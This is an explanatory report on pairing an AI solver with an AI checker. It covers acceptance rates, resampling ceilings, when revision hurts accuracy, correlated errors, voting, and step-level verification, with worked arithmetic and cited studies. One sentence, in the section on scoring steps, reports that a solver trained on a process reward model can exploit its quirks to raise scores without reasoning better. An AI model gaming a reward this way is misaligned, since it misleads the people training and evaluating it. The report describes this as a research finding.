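# Pairing an AI solver with an AI checker, and the evidence on accuracy

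## The two roles and how they work together

In a solver-checker pair, one AI agent, the solver, answers a question, and a second agent, the checker, examines the answer before anyone relies on it. Research papers also call the checker a verifier, a critic or a reviewer.

The solver and the checker are usually both language models. A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the text so far. It learns to do this in training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. A likely continuation can still be false, which is one source of the errors a checker has to find. An agent is a language model that another program runs to carry out a task. That program gives the model instructions and earlier results, sometimes adds tools such as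 a search engine, and acts on the model's output. Two agents can therefore use the same model with different instructions.

A single agent's output goes straight to the user. With a checker, the output is only a proposal, and the designer has to decide what happens if it fails the check. The pair can also discard a correct answer, which a lone solver cannot do. Each check requires at least one more model run.

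Researchers trained early checkers specifically for the job. Cobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems and used its scores to pick the best of many attempts. Training such a checker requires many solutions labeled right or wrong. As general-purpose models improved, researchers could skip this training and instruct an ordinary model to judge an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined 37 models this way, each as both solver and checker. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) returned to training in *Dr. MAS*, but trained the solver and checker together, rewarding both when the pair's final answer was right.

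### One round on a small problem

Take an invented question. A train leaves at 9:40, arrives at 12:10 and averages 80 km/h; how far does it travel? The solver writes:

1. From 9:40 to 12:10 is 2 hours 30 minutes.
2. 2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours.
3. 2.3 × 80 = 184, so the train travels 184 km.

Step 2 is wrong. Thirty minutes is half an hour, so the journey takes 2.5 hours and covers 200 km. The multiplication in step 3 is correct, but it uses the wrong time from step 2.

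The checker receives the question and the solver's text, writes out its own reasoning, and ends with a verdict and a reason, such as "reject, because step 2 treats 30 minutes as three tenths of an hour." It gives one verdict for the whole solution in a final-answer check and one for each step in a step check, where step 1 would pass and step 2 would fail.

Feng and colleagues' mathematics system works almost exactly this way. Its instructions tell the checker to review every step, formula and conclusion, then end with one of two fixed words, approve or reject, because the surrounding program cannot act on a paragraph of mixed remarks. The program returns the answer if the checker approves it, and otherwise calls the solver again with the checker's comments. It allows at most two such loops.

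Revision is one way to handle a rejection. The solver can use the checker's reason to locate the error, for example in step 2. But the reason can be wrong, and it may then lead the solver to change a correct answer.

A system can instead discard the attempt and generate a new one. Language models choose their words with some randomness, so a second try at the train problem may well convert the minutes properly. Engineers call this rejection sampling, and it requires only a yes or no from the checker. Lu and colleagues tried it with up to ten attempts per problem. If the checker rejected all ten, they kept the last one, so a wrong answer could still get through. Another weakness is that on problems the solver nearly always gets wrong, each new attempt gives the checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

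The remaining option is to decline, by returning no answer or passing the question to a person. This makes sense when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, as with a drug dose.

If the checker overlooks step 2, the user receives the answer 184 km and may trust it more because a second agent approved it.

### Mutual checking, voting and debate

In the train example, only one agent checks the other. In other pairs, both agents answer the question, review each other's work, and revise until they agree or reach a set number of rounds. Agreement is a convenient signal to stop, but the agents can also agree because both converted the minutes wrongly. This is false agreement, in which both models accept the same false claim and nobody is warned.

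A voting system collects several separate attempts and returns the most common answer without reviewing any of them. If three of five attempts arrive at 184 km, it returns 184 km, even if a reader would easily spot the slip in step 2. A checker that reads the steps could reject those three and keep the other two.

Debate also differs from pairing a solver with a checker. In a debate, two agents argue for opposing answers, and a human or machine judge picks between them. Unlike a debater, a checker has no side to defend, and its verdict determines what the system does next.

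### Which model takes which role

A solver and a checker can be paired in three ways. In self-checking, the same model does both jobs. In same-family checking, the checker is a different model from the solver's family, such as a large Llama model judging a small one's work. In cross-family checking, the checker comes from another family, such as a Qwen model judging a Llama model's work.

What counts as a model family is partly a matter of convention. Lu and colleagues put a base model, which has had only its first training on text, in a different family from the version its developer later trained to follow instructions and reason. Their figures therefore count a base Llama 3 model that judges an instruction-trained Llama 3 model as a cross-family checker, though many readers would expect that term to mean a model from a different developer.

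The solver and checker can also be the same model. Feng and colleagues tested a mathematics pair that shared one set of weights and differed only in instructions, so the model was checking its own work. They also tested a version in which each role had its own copy of the same Qwen3 model, and the copies diverged during training. Under a standard training method, a single agent built on the smaller Qwen3 model averaged 55.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, the pair with shared weights 56.8% and the pair with separate weights 57.5%. With the larger model, the averages were 56.6%, 57.8% and 58.1%. A training method that Feng and colleagues designed for groups of agents raised the pairs to between 59.0% and 62.3%. Under that method, separate weights did better with the smaller model but worse with the larger one, so the results give no clear reason to prefer either version. They also do not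 isolate the value of checking, because a solver that may revise gets a second try at the problem as well as a review.

### Counting a checker's hits and misses

Suppose a solver answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A checker then gives a verdict on each answer, with these invented results:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 28 | 40 |
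| All answers | 66 | 34 | 100 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 12 of 40, or 30%. Accepted-answer accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct, 54 of 66, or about 82%. This accuracy matters most to a user, who sees only the accepted answers. Without a checker, 60% of the answers the user saw would have been correct. Lu and colleagues call the difference, about 22 percentage points, verifier gain.

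Two checkers can give the same number of right verdicts but differ in how many of the answers they accept are correct. The checker in the table gives 82 right verdicts out of 100, accepting 54 correct answers and rejecting 28 wrong ones. Of the 66 answers it accepts, about 82% are correct. A more lenient checker that accepted all 60 correct answers and 18 of the wrong ones would also give 82 right verdicts, but only about 77% of its 78 accepted answers would be correct. Lu and colleagues found that in real models, the share of right verdicts was an unreliable guide to how much a checker improved a solver.

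Accepted-answer accuracy can also mislead. A checker that accepted only ten answers out of 100, all of them correct, would score 100% but leave 90 questions open. Accuracy needs to be reported with the number of answers the checker accepts.

### Three things that "accuracy" can mean

Everything so far depends on someone being able to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Studies use different methods to determine correctness, and their accuracy figures measure at least three different properties.

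Reasoning is correct when each step follows from the ones before it. In the train problem, a checker can judge this using only what is on the page. Many mathematics tests measure only whether the final answer is right. For problems with a single right answer, Lu and colleagues compared the solver's final result with the answer key. This common procedure gives full marks to a solution in which two errors cancel out.

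A checker can judge a factual claim only if it learned the fact in training or can look it up. It can't work out by reasoning alone whether a treaty dates from 1871 or 1873.

Faithfulness to a supplied document is separate from both. If a contract sets a notice period of 60 days and a summary gives 30, the summary is unfaithful, even if 30 days is customary elsewhere. A faithful summary of a mistaken document repeats the mistake. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks, among the tests of faithfulness. The graders compare each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material invention receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

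The word "verifier" can also refer to a different role. Feng and colleagues also built a three-agent system for questions that require a search engine, and its verifier decides whether the search results are sufficient to answer the question. It acts before there is an answer, so its success provides little evidence about checking as this report uses the term.

Factual accuracy depends a good deal on what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this for the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The firm now uses a 3,000-question version. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate is near 100% for a model that always guesses and 0% for one that always admits ignorance.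 *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026) reports rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, 79%. Its net score of 67, which is correct answers minus wrong ones per hundred questions, implies that it gets about 12% wrong, more than half of those it fails to answer correctly. Wide knowledge evidently does not stop a model from guessing, and a checker that guesses may approve a solver's guess.

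### Why a second agent might help

Designers of these pairs hope for two things. The first is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Solving a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits in its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Step 2 of the train problem is also easy to check, because a reader can judge that line alone by knowing how many minutes are in an hour. The advantage shrinks or disappears for bare facts. A checker that doesn't know the treaty's date is no better able to judge "1871" than the solver was to produce it. Lu and colleagues found this pattern across their nine sets of problems, with larger gains from checking in logic and mathematics than in tasks that depend on recalled knowledge. Their checkers had no search engine, and access to one changes the comparison because the checker can then find evidence that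 the solver never had.

The other hope is that a different model will make different mistakes. A model that has just written 2.3 hours for 2 hours 30 minutes may miss the error when it rereads its work, while a model with other training may catch it. Lu and colleagues compared the text of different models' solutions and found that checkers accepted wrong solutions more often when the solver's solutions were more similar to their own. That favours a checker from another family, but family is only a rough guide to how much two models differ. Developers train their models on much of the same public writing, and if the solver and checker have both learned the same false claim from it, the checker is unlikely to catch the error.

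## What probability theory predicts

Simple algebra predicts how much shared errors limit what a checker can add, and how much the pair gains from trying again, revising or declining to answer after a rejection. The simplest calculations assume that all questions are equally hard and that errors are independent. Neither assumption holds for real models, and the predictions change a good deal without them.

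### From acceptance rates to accuracy

Let a be the solver's accuracy, T the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. The solver gets a share a of all questions right and the checker accepts T of these, so correct accepted answers make up aT of the total. Wrong accepted answers make up (1 − a)F. Dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives

accepted-answer accuracy = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F)

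In the earlier table, a was 0.6, T was 0.9 and F was 0.3, so the formula gives 0.54 / 0.66, or 81.8%. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Acceptance multiplies these odds by T/F, which is 3 here, giving 4.5 to 1, or 81.8% again. The checker affects the accuracy of accepted answers only through the ratio T/F. A checker that accepts 30% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones gives the same 81.8%, although it accepts 22 answers in 100 instead of 66.

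Subtracting the solver's own accuracy gives the verifier gain:

verifier gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

The gain is positive whenever the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, as with a checker that tosses a coin, the gain is zero. The factor a(1 − a) makes the gain small for a solver that is nearly always right. The checker in the table adds 21.8 points to a solver with 60% accuracy but only 3.3 points to one with 95%. It still helps the better solver, cutting its share of wrong answers from 5% to 1.7%. Differences in gain between strong and weak solvers therefore partly reflect their starting accuracy.

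Some checkers give a score instead of a verdict, and the designer sets the minimum score an answer needs to pass. Raising this threshold lowers both T and F, and it improves accuracy only if F falls by the larger proportion. The solver also needs more attempts before an answer passes. Dorner and colleagues proved that results at a strict threshold cannot be predicted from results at a lenient one. Two checkers that do equally well when the solver makes few attempts per question can do very differently when it makes many.

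### Why more attempts reach a ceiling

In rejection sampling, each attempt passes with probability q = aT + (1 − a)F, so the solver needs 1/q attempts on average, about 1.5 in the example. If the attempts are independent, an answer that passes on the tenth attempt is exactly as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the probability that a system returns a correct answer within N attempts, counting it as a failure if nothing passes:

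success after N attempts = (aT / q) × (1 − (1 − q)^N)

The first factor is accepted-answer accuracy, and the second is the chance that the checker has accepted an answer by then. More attempts raise only the second factor. In the example, success is 54% after one attempt, 72.4% after two, 78.6% after three and 81.4% after five, and it stays below 81.8% however many attempts are made.

The 54% is lower than the solver's own 60% because the checker discards some correct answers and nothing replaces them. Iyengar found the same effect in the records of an agent that repairs software. With one attempt per problem, filtering the repairs through a checker cut the share of problems solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

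Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that this ceiling can prevent a weak model from matching a stronger one, however many attempts it makes. Resampling does not reduce the chance that a wrong answer passes the check, so the weak model cannot catch up if its accepted-answer accuracy is below the strong model's accuracy on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using its standard tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests as the answer key. Several weaker models had a ceiling below what GPT-4o achieved in one attempt. The argument does not apply to a checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as a program that verifies formal proofs. In that case F is zero, the ceiling is 100%, and false rejections only add to the number of attempts needed.

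F also depends on the solver. Iyengar found that HumanEval's standard tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A strong model's errors are subtler, so a false acceptance rate measured with one solver does little to predict the rate with another. The strong model's accepted programs are still more reliable, because it writes far fewer wrong ones.

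Differences in problem difficulty make resampling even less attractive. Stroebl and colleagues built a small model of this with values observed for Llama 3.1 8B. In the model, 58% of problems are easy, and the solver gets 87% of its attempts right on easy problems and 13% on hard ones. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. About 16% of the programs accepted on a first attempt are wrong. Most easy problems pass on that attempt, so the problems that need a second are mainly hard ones, and 42% of the programs accepted then are wrong. On the third attempt, 58% of accepted programs are wrong. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is not worth making, even if it is free.

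For the same mixture, the simple formula overestimates the accuracy that resampling can reach. Applied to all the problems together, it gives an accepted-answer accuracy of 83.5%. Unlimited resampling would reach only 71.6%, because every hard problem eventually gets an accepted answer too, and most of those answers are wrong. Lu and colleagues calculate verifier gain from pooled questions in this way and treat it as the limit of resampling. They found that it correlated well with the improvement from actual resampling, and better with ten attempts than with three. The correlation supports using verifier gain to compare pairs, but it does not show that the predicted improvements are the right size, since predictions that were all too high could correlate just as well.

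### When revision does harm

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separates the right answers that revision spoils from the wrong ones that it repairs. Let H be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, and R the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. The new accuracy is the right answers that survive plus the wrong answers that the pair repairs:

new accuracy = a(1 − H) + (1 − a)R

With a separate checker, H and R are each the product of two rates: how often the checker rejects an answer, and how often the solver's revision then changes whether it is right. Suppose the solver is 70% accurate. The checker rejects 10% of its right answers and the solver makes half of those wrong, so H is 5%. The checker rejects 80% of the wrong answers and the solver corrects 40% of those, so R is 32%. Of every 100 answers, on average, 66.5 were right and stay right, and 9.6 were wrong and become right.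 Accuracy rises from 70% to 76.1%.

In this example, the solver's ability to use criticism matters more than the quality of the checking. A checker that caught every error and raised no false alarms would bring accuracy only to 82%, because the solver would still repair just 40% of its mistakes. If the solver could repair every mistake the original checker caught, accuracy would be 90.5%. If the system instead withheld the answers the original checker rejected, the user would see 69 of the 100 answers, and 91.3% of those would be right.

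Revision lowers accuracy when it spoils more answers than it repairs (aH > (1 − a)R). This happens once the solver's accuracy exceeds R / (R + H), because a more accurate solver has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. With the rates above, the break-even accuracy is 0.32 / 0.37, or 86.5%, and a solver that started at 95% would fall to about 92%.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports two contrasting cases, though its models revised their own answers without a separate checker. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17% accuracy on school mathematics. It corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, and its accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B started at 89% on yes-or-no questions about short texts, just above its break-even point of about 87%. It also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and made only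 5.4% of its right ones wrong, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points.

Each further round of revision applies the same formula to the new accuracy. In the worked example, accuracy rises from 76.1% to 79.9% and then 82.4%, approaching the break-even point of 86.5%, where repairs and losses cancel out. A solver that started above that level would fall towards it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight sets of questions. The curve they predicted from rates measured in a single round stayed close to the actual accuracy over five rounds. Their models were simply asked the question again, so the test does not show that the rates stay constant when a checker repeats the same mistaken objection in every round.

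### When both models make the same mistake

So far T and F have been given numbers, with no account of where they come from. One source is the overlap between the two models' errors. Let p1 be the solver's error rate, p2 the checker's, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's errors say nothing about the other's. The chance that both are wrong on the same question is

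p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2))

The formula follows from scoring each model 1 when it errs and 0 when it does not. The covariance of the two scores is the chance that both err minus p1p2. Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)). Rearranging gives the formula.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies this identity to false agreement. Two models judge the same list of claims, and only errors on the false claims are counted. The overlap cannot exceed min(p1, p2), because two models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes. With error rates of 10% and 5%, independent models both accept 0.5% of false claims, but models with the same error rates could both accept up to 5% if their errors overlapped completely.

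In a blind check, the checker answers each question without seeing the solver's answer, and the pair accepts an answer when the two agree. In this example, the solver errs on 30% of the questions and the checker on 20%. Each question has two options, only one of them wrong, so two wrong answers always match.

| | Independent errors | r = 0.4 | Every checker error is also a solver error |
|---|---|---|---|
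| Both right | 56% | 63.3% | 70% |
| Both wrong | 6% | 13.3% | 20% |
| Share accepted | 62% | 76.7% | 90% |
| Accepted-answer accuracy | 90.3% | 82.6% | 77.8% |
| Share of solver errors caught | 80% | 56% | 33% |

The checker is 80% accurate in all three columns. As its errors overlap more with the solver's, the pair agrees more often, so its answers look more certain, but agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. An operator without an answer key can see only the share of answers accepted, so would probably pick the pair in the last column. The middle column is realistic, since Gorbett and colleagues measured average correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.4.

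Rejections also become more reliable. The solver is wrong in 63% of disagreements when errors are independent, and in all of them in the last column. A checker that shares many of the solver's errors rejects few answers, but its rejections are worth acting on.

A designer who wants to reduce false agreement can look for a checker whose errors differ more from the solver's or for a more accurate one. In the middle column, r is 0.4, the checker's error rate is 20%, and accepted-answer accuracy is 82.6%. Lowering r to 0.3 raises that accuracy to 84.2%, while lowering the checker's error rate to 15% instead raises it to 85.7%. A checker with an r of 0.2 but an error rate of 30% would lower it to 80.1%. Choosing an unusual model for its diversity can therefore lower accuracy if the model is also weaker.

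### Why open-ended questions are kinder to a pair

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong must give the same answer. If the question asks for a year, one may say 1871 and the other 1874, and the disagreement exposes the error. Let c be the chance that two wrong answers match. Then only a share c of the cases where both models are wrong slips through:

accepted-answer accuracy = P(both right) / (P(both right) + c × P(both wrong))

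With two options, c is 1 because two wrong answers always match. With four options, if the three wrong ones were equally likely to be chosen, independent models would match in a third of their joint errors. Accepted-answer accuracy in the first column of the table would then rise from 90.3% to 96.6%. If half of the joint errors matched, accepted-answer accuracy in the middle column would rise from 82.6% to 90.5%.

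How much of this advantage remains depends on how wrong answers are distributed. When both models give the same wrong answer because of a popular misconception, c is close to 1 however many answers are possible. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) analyse a system that draws answers until one leads by a fixed number of votes. As their worst case, they assume that every wrong vote goes to the same wrong answer.

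The advantage also depends on the form of the check. A checker that is shown the answer "1871" and must mark it right or wrong is again answering a yes-or-no question, so it can approve a wrong answer without having arrived at the same one itself. A blind check, in which the checker answers without seeing the solver's answer, keeps the advantage but requires deciding when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

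### How much extra checkers add

The classic argument for using several checkers instead of one is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is more likely than not to be right on a question with two possible answers, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. When independent voters are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters and 90.1% of the time with nine.

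The theorem applies only loosely to one solver and one checker. When the two models disagree, neither can outvote the other, and the tie does not show which is right. The pair becomes more accurate by withholding or retrying those answers.

For larger groups the difficulty is the assumption of independence. If k voters have errors with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

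effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n, while averaging k votes with an average correlation of r multiplies it by (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. Setting the two equal gives n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r), the number of independent votes equivalent to k correlated ones. At r = 0.4, two votes are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes and nine are equivalent to 2.1. As k grows, n approaches 1/r, which is 2.5 at this correlation. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 on one set of questions, which made nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

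Effective votes measure the information in an average and do not translate directly into accuracy. The formula also treats every pair of voters as equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a second method that does not need this assumption and got nearly the same number.

More votes can make a check worse. If a wrong answer is so plausible that each checker accepts it with probability 0.7, a majority of nine will accept it about 90% of the time, by the same arithmetic as in Condorcet's jury theorem. Iyengar worked out that majority voting lowers the ceiling on a question if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, since T/F then falls.

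Both outcomes occur with real checkers. Iyengar compared one randomly chosen verdict from a group of eight models with the majority of nine. On MATH-500, which contains competition mathematics problems, the majority accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, up from 50.7% with a single verdict, and 95.5% of right answers, up from 93.1%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, and the extra verdicts made almost no difference to the share of problems solved. On GPQA, which contains difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. With 64 attempts per question, it raised success by 4.8 points. Fewer of the wrong GPQA answers were accepted by most of the checkers, so a majority could outvote the checkers that accepted them.

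### What checking every step can add

Long solutions give a solver many chances to go wrong. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of error, all 20 are right with probability 0.98^20, or 66.8%. If a check after each step gets 80% of the errors fixed before the solver continues, the error rate per step falls to 0.4%, and the whole solution is right 92.3% of the time. Step checks are attractive mainly because small improvements at each step multiply over the length of a solution.

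Meyerson and colleagues took this furthest, with voting at every step in place of a checker. Their system solved a 20-disk version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, making more than a million moves without an error. If each vote is right 98% of the time and the winning answer must lead by two votes, their formula gives an accuracy of 99.96% per step, even in the worst case, where there is only one rival answer. Over 20 steps, that comes to 99.2%. The formula assumes that successive votes are independent. The puzzle also suits the method because it is clear in advance what counts as one step.

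The 92.3% figure assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step. False alarms accumulate over a solution just as errors do. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, and the solver makes one in five of those wrong when revising them, then 1% of correct steps become wrong and the chance of a fully correct solution falls from 92.3% to 75.7%. If 1.6% of correct steps became wrong this way, the step check would bring no benefit. A system that discards the whole solution if the checker rejects any step does worse, because with the same 5% false-alarm rate, only 36% of flawless 20-step solutions would pass.

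*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies how small checker errors build up. It shows that a solver can limit the damage by backtracking, or returning to an earlier step and trying another path.

A second check on every step helps only if it can catch errors the first one missed. If the two checks missed errors independently, together they would catch 96% of them, and 98.4% of solutions would be fully correct. If the checker overlooked the same errors both times, the share of fully correct solutions would stay at 92.3%.

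The solver's errors are not independent of one another either. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes an experiment that tests more directly whether earlier errors cause later ones. The researchers inserted errors into the record of a model's earlier work and measured its accuracy at the hundredth turn. Accuracy fell as the number of errors in the record rose, including in larger models.

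This clustering does not change the 66.8%, provided that 2% is the error rate when all earlier steps are right, because a solution stops being flawless at its first error. It does make early repair more valuable, because fixing step 3 also removes a bad example from the text the solver reads as it writes step 4.

The calculation also assumes that the system acts on an error once there is evidence of it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, evidence of the error was in the record before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but the response never removed the error. Because the sample contained only failures, it cannot show how often agents repair errors. It does show that catching errors and repairing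 them need to be measured separately, and a single figure of 80% does not distinguish the two.

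## How checkers examine answers and steps, and how often they find the error

How often a checker catches an error depends on the material it receives, its instructions and the kind of error. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where experts usually agree on whether a step is right and researchers can compare a checker's verdicts with the experts'.

### Judging a finished solution

The most common procedure is to check the final answer after written reasoning. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) gives two sets of instructions for this check. In the first, the checker is told to read from the beginning, stop at the first faulty step and quote it. In the second, it is told to act as a coordinator at the International Mathematical Olympiad and reject the solution if it has any of the listed faults, including missing cases and theorems applied without confirming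 their conditions.

Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Critic-CoT*, trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct to check its own solutions step by step, so that it could restart from the first faulty step. Revising solutions this way raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems only from 57.6% to 57.8%. The checks helped more when the model used them to filter attempts before a vote. A vote among all 512 attempts was right 65.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% when the model first discarded attempts it judged to have a faulty step.

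Checkers of this kind tend to miss gaps in an argument that reads well. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. Human annotators rejected the step, but ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, acting as the checker, approved it without mentioning the gap. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that checkers miss such errors because language models learn mostly from correct or nearly correct solutions, so a plausible but flawed one easily misleads them.

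In a blind check, the checker solves the problem without seeing the solver's work, so the solver's argument cannot sway it. But comparing the two answers cannot reveal faulty reasoning that led to the right answer, and it does not work for proofs, which have no short answer to compare.

### Scoring each step

A process reward model is a language model trained to score the individual steps of a solution. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) describes one version. For each step, the model receives the question and the solution up to that point, and returns the probability that the step contains no error. The product of these probabilities is the score for the whole solution. If the three steps of the train problem scored 0.98, 0.10 and 0.90, the solution would score about 0.09, and the low score for the second step would show that the error is probably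 there.

Step 3 of that problem correctly multiplies the wrong time, so whether it counts as wrong depends on the definition. Pandit and colleagues count every step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong, but a checker that judged only the multiplication would mark step 3 correct. Some tests avoid the issue because the checker only has to find the first faulty step.

The meaning of a score also depends on the labels used in training. Paying experts to mark steps is expensive, so researchers often have a solver continue from a given step many times and count how many continuations reach the right answer. Pandit and colleagues point out that this measures whether a step can lead to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. A capable solver may recover from a mistake, so a wrong step can get a good label.

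Zheng and colleagues also used no human marking. They kept a criticism of a wrong solution only if the revision that followed reached the right answer. If a solution had the right answer but the checker still found a faulty step, they suspected the criticism was wrong and asked for another. This rule keeps many false alarms out of the training data, but it also discards correct criticisms of solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step.

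Biased scores do more harm when developers use them to train a solver. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a solver can learn to exploit quirks of a process reward model and raise its scores without reasoning any better.

### Working forward and backward

A solution can consist entirely of valid steps and still give a wrong answer. For example, squaring both sides of √(x + 6) = x gives x² = x + 6, which rearranges to (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x must be 3 or −2. Each line follows from the one before, but −2 does not solve the original equation, because √4 is 2, not −2. A checker that reads forward through the steps could approve every line of a solution that gives both values, but substituting each value into the original equation would reveal the error.

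Zhang and colleagues built a checker with two agents. The forward agent splits the solution into small steps and tests whether each one justifies the next. The backward agent starts from the conclusion and tests whether it meets every condition in the problem and whether the solution contains the necessary proof. Each agent writes a plan and follows it, running Python code for calculations when needed. Each agent then returns true or false, and the system combines the two agents' confidence in "true" into one score.

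The researchers trained one small model, Qwen3-4B, for both roles. They trained it on 15,000 example checks and then on 50,000 more, using a reward that depended only on whether its verdict was right. They then used it to pick the best of 128 attempts at each problem in a set based on China's university entrance exam. Its picks were right 57.4% of the time, compared with 51.9% for Qwen3-4B without this training and 54.3% for a process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. On easier school problems, the process reward model did better, at 95.4% to 93.3%.

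Each agent was competitive on its own, and the two together did best. A full check took 323 seconds on average, compared with 119 for one reading by the base model. The agents run on the same model, so both can make the same mistake. Working backward is also less conclusive for a proof than for an equation, because an unsound argument can reach a true conclusion.

### Checking while the solver is still working

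A check on finished work comes too late to stop the solver from building on its mistakes. In *A Nash Equilibrium Framework for Training-Free Multimodal Step Verification*, Sinha, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026) check each new step before the solver builds on it, in problems about images. The solver proposes three versions of the step, and three judges score each version from 0 to 1. One assesses whether the image supports it, another whether it follows from the earlier steps, and the third whether it stays on the question. No judge sees the others' scores.

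The method treats disagreement as a warning. Scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 have the same average as three scores of 0.6, but one judge may have found a serious fault. The program pulls each judge's score toward the others:

adjusted score = (average of the other judges' adjusted scores + λ × the judge's original score) / (1 + λ)

A larger λ gives the original score more weight. A step passes if its adjusted scores average more than 0.6 and differ from that average by less than 0.1 on average. These limits still allow considerable disagreement. With the published settings, original scores of 0.95 for the image, 0.35 for logic and 0.65 for relevance become 0.81, 0.54 and 0.67, and the step passes. If no version passes, the program ranks them by average score minus spread, so it can still accept a doubtful step.

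Accuracy rose on all six sets of problems, by 2.4 to 22.2 percentage points, and the system took 3.8 times as long as the solver alone. Part of the gain may come from having three versions of each step to choose from. The solver and the judges all ran on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so they could misread an image in the same way.

The solver can also choose when to request a check. In *AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the solver can put an intermediate conclusion between two markers. A program sends the conclusion to a verify agent and adds the agent's reply to the solver's text, and the solver continues from there. In the train problem, the solver could submit "2 hours 30 minutes is 2.3 hours" before multiplying. This saves effort on routine steps, but the error will go unchecked if the solver is confident in the 2.3.

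Liu and colleagues used the verify agent only in training, alongside agents that supplied knowledge and solved parts of the problem. The solver received a reward when its final answer was right, which taught it when to ask these agents for help and how to use their replies. After training, it worked alone and scored better in mathematics, science and programming. These scores show that such help can train a better solver, but they do not measure what a checker adds when the solver is in use.

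### Code and proof assistants

A checker that can run code tests a claim in the solution by writing a program for it and reading the result. The program does not make the errors a language model picks up in training. This method catches arithmetic slips reliably, but it tests only what the checker writes into the code. In the train problem, a program that multiplied 2.3 by 80 would confirm the answer of 184. The checker would find the error only if it also used code to convert the minutes.

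Some checks don't need a language model. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), each operation in a solution has declared input and output types, and a program tests every step against them. The method needs no labeled steps. However, a wrong value can still pass if it has the right type. For example, 2.3 hours would pass as a length of time even if the correct answer were a different number of hours.

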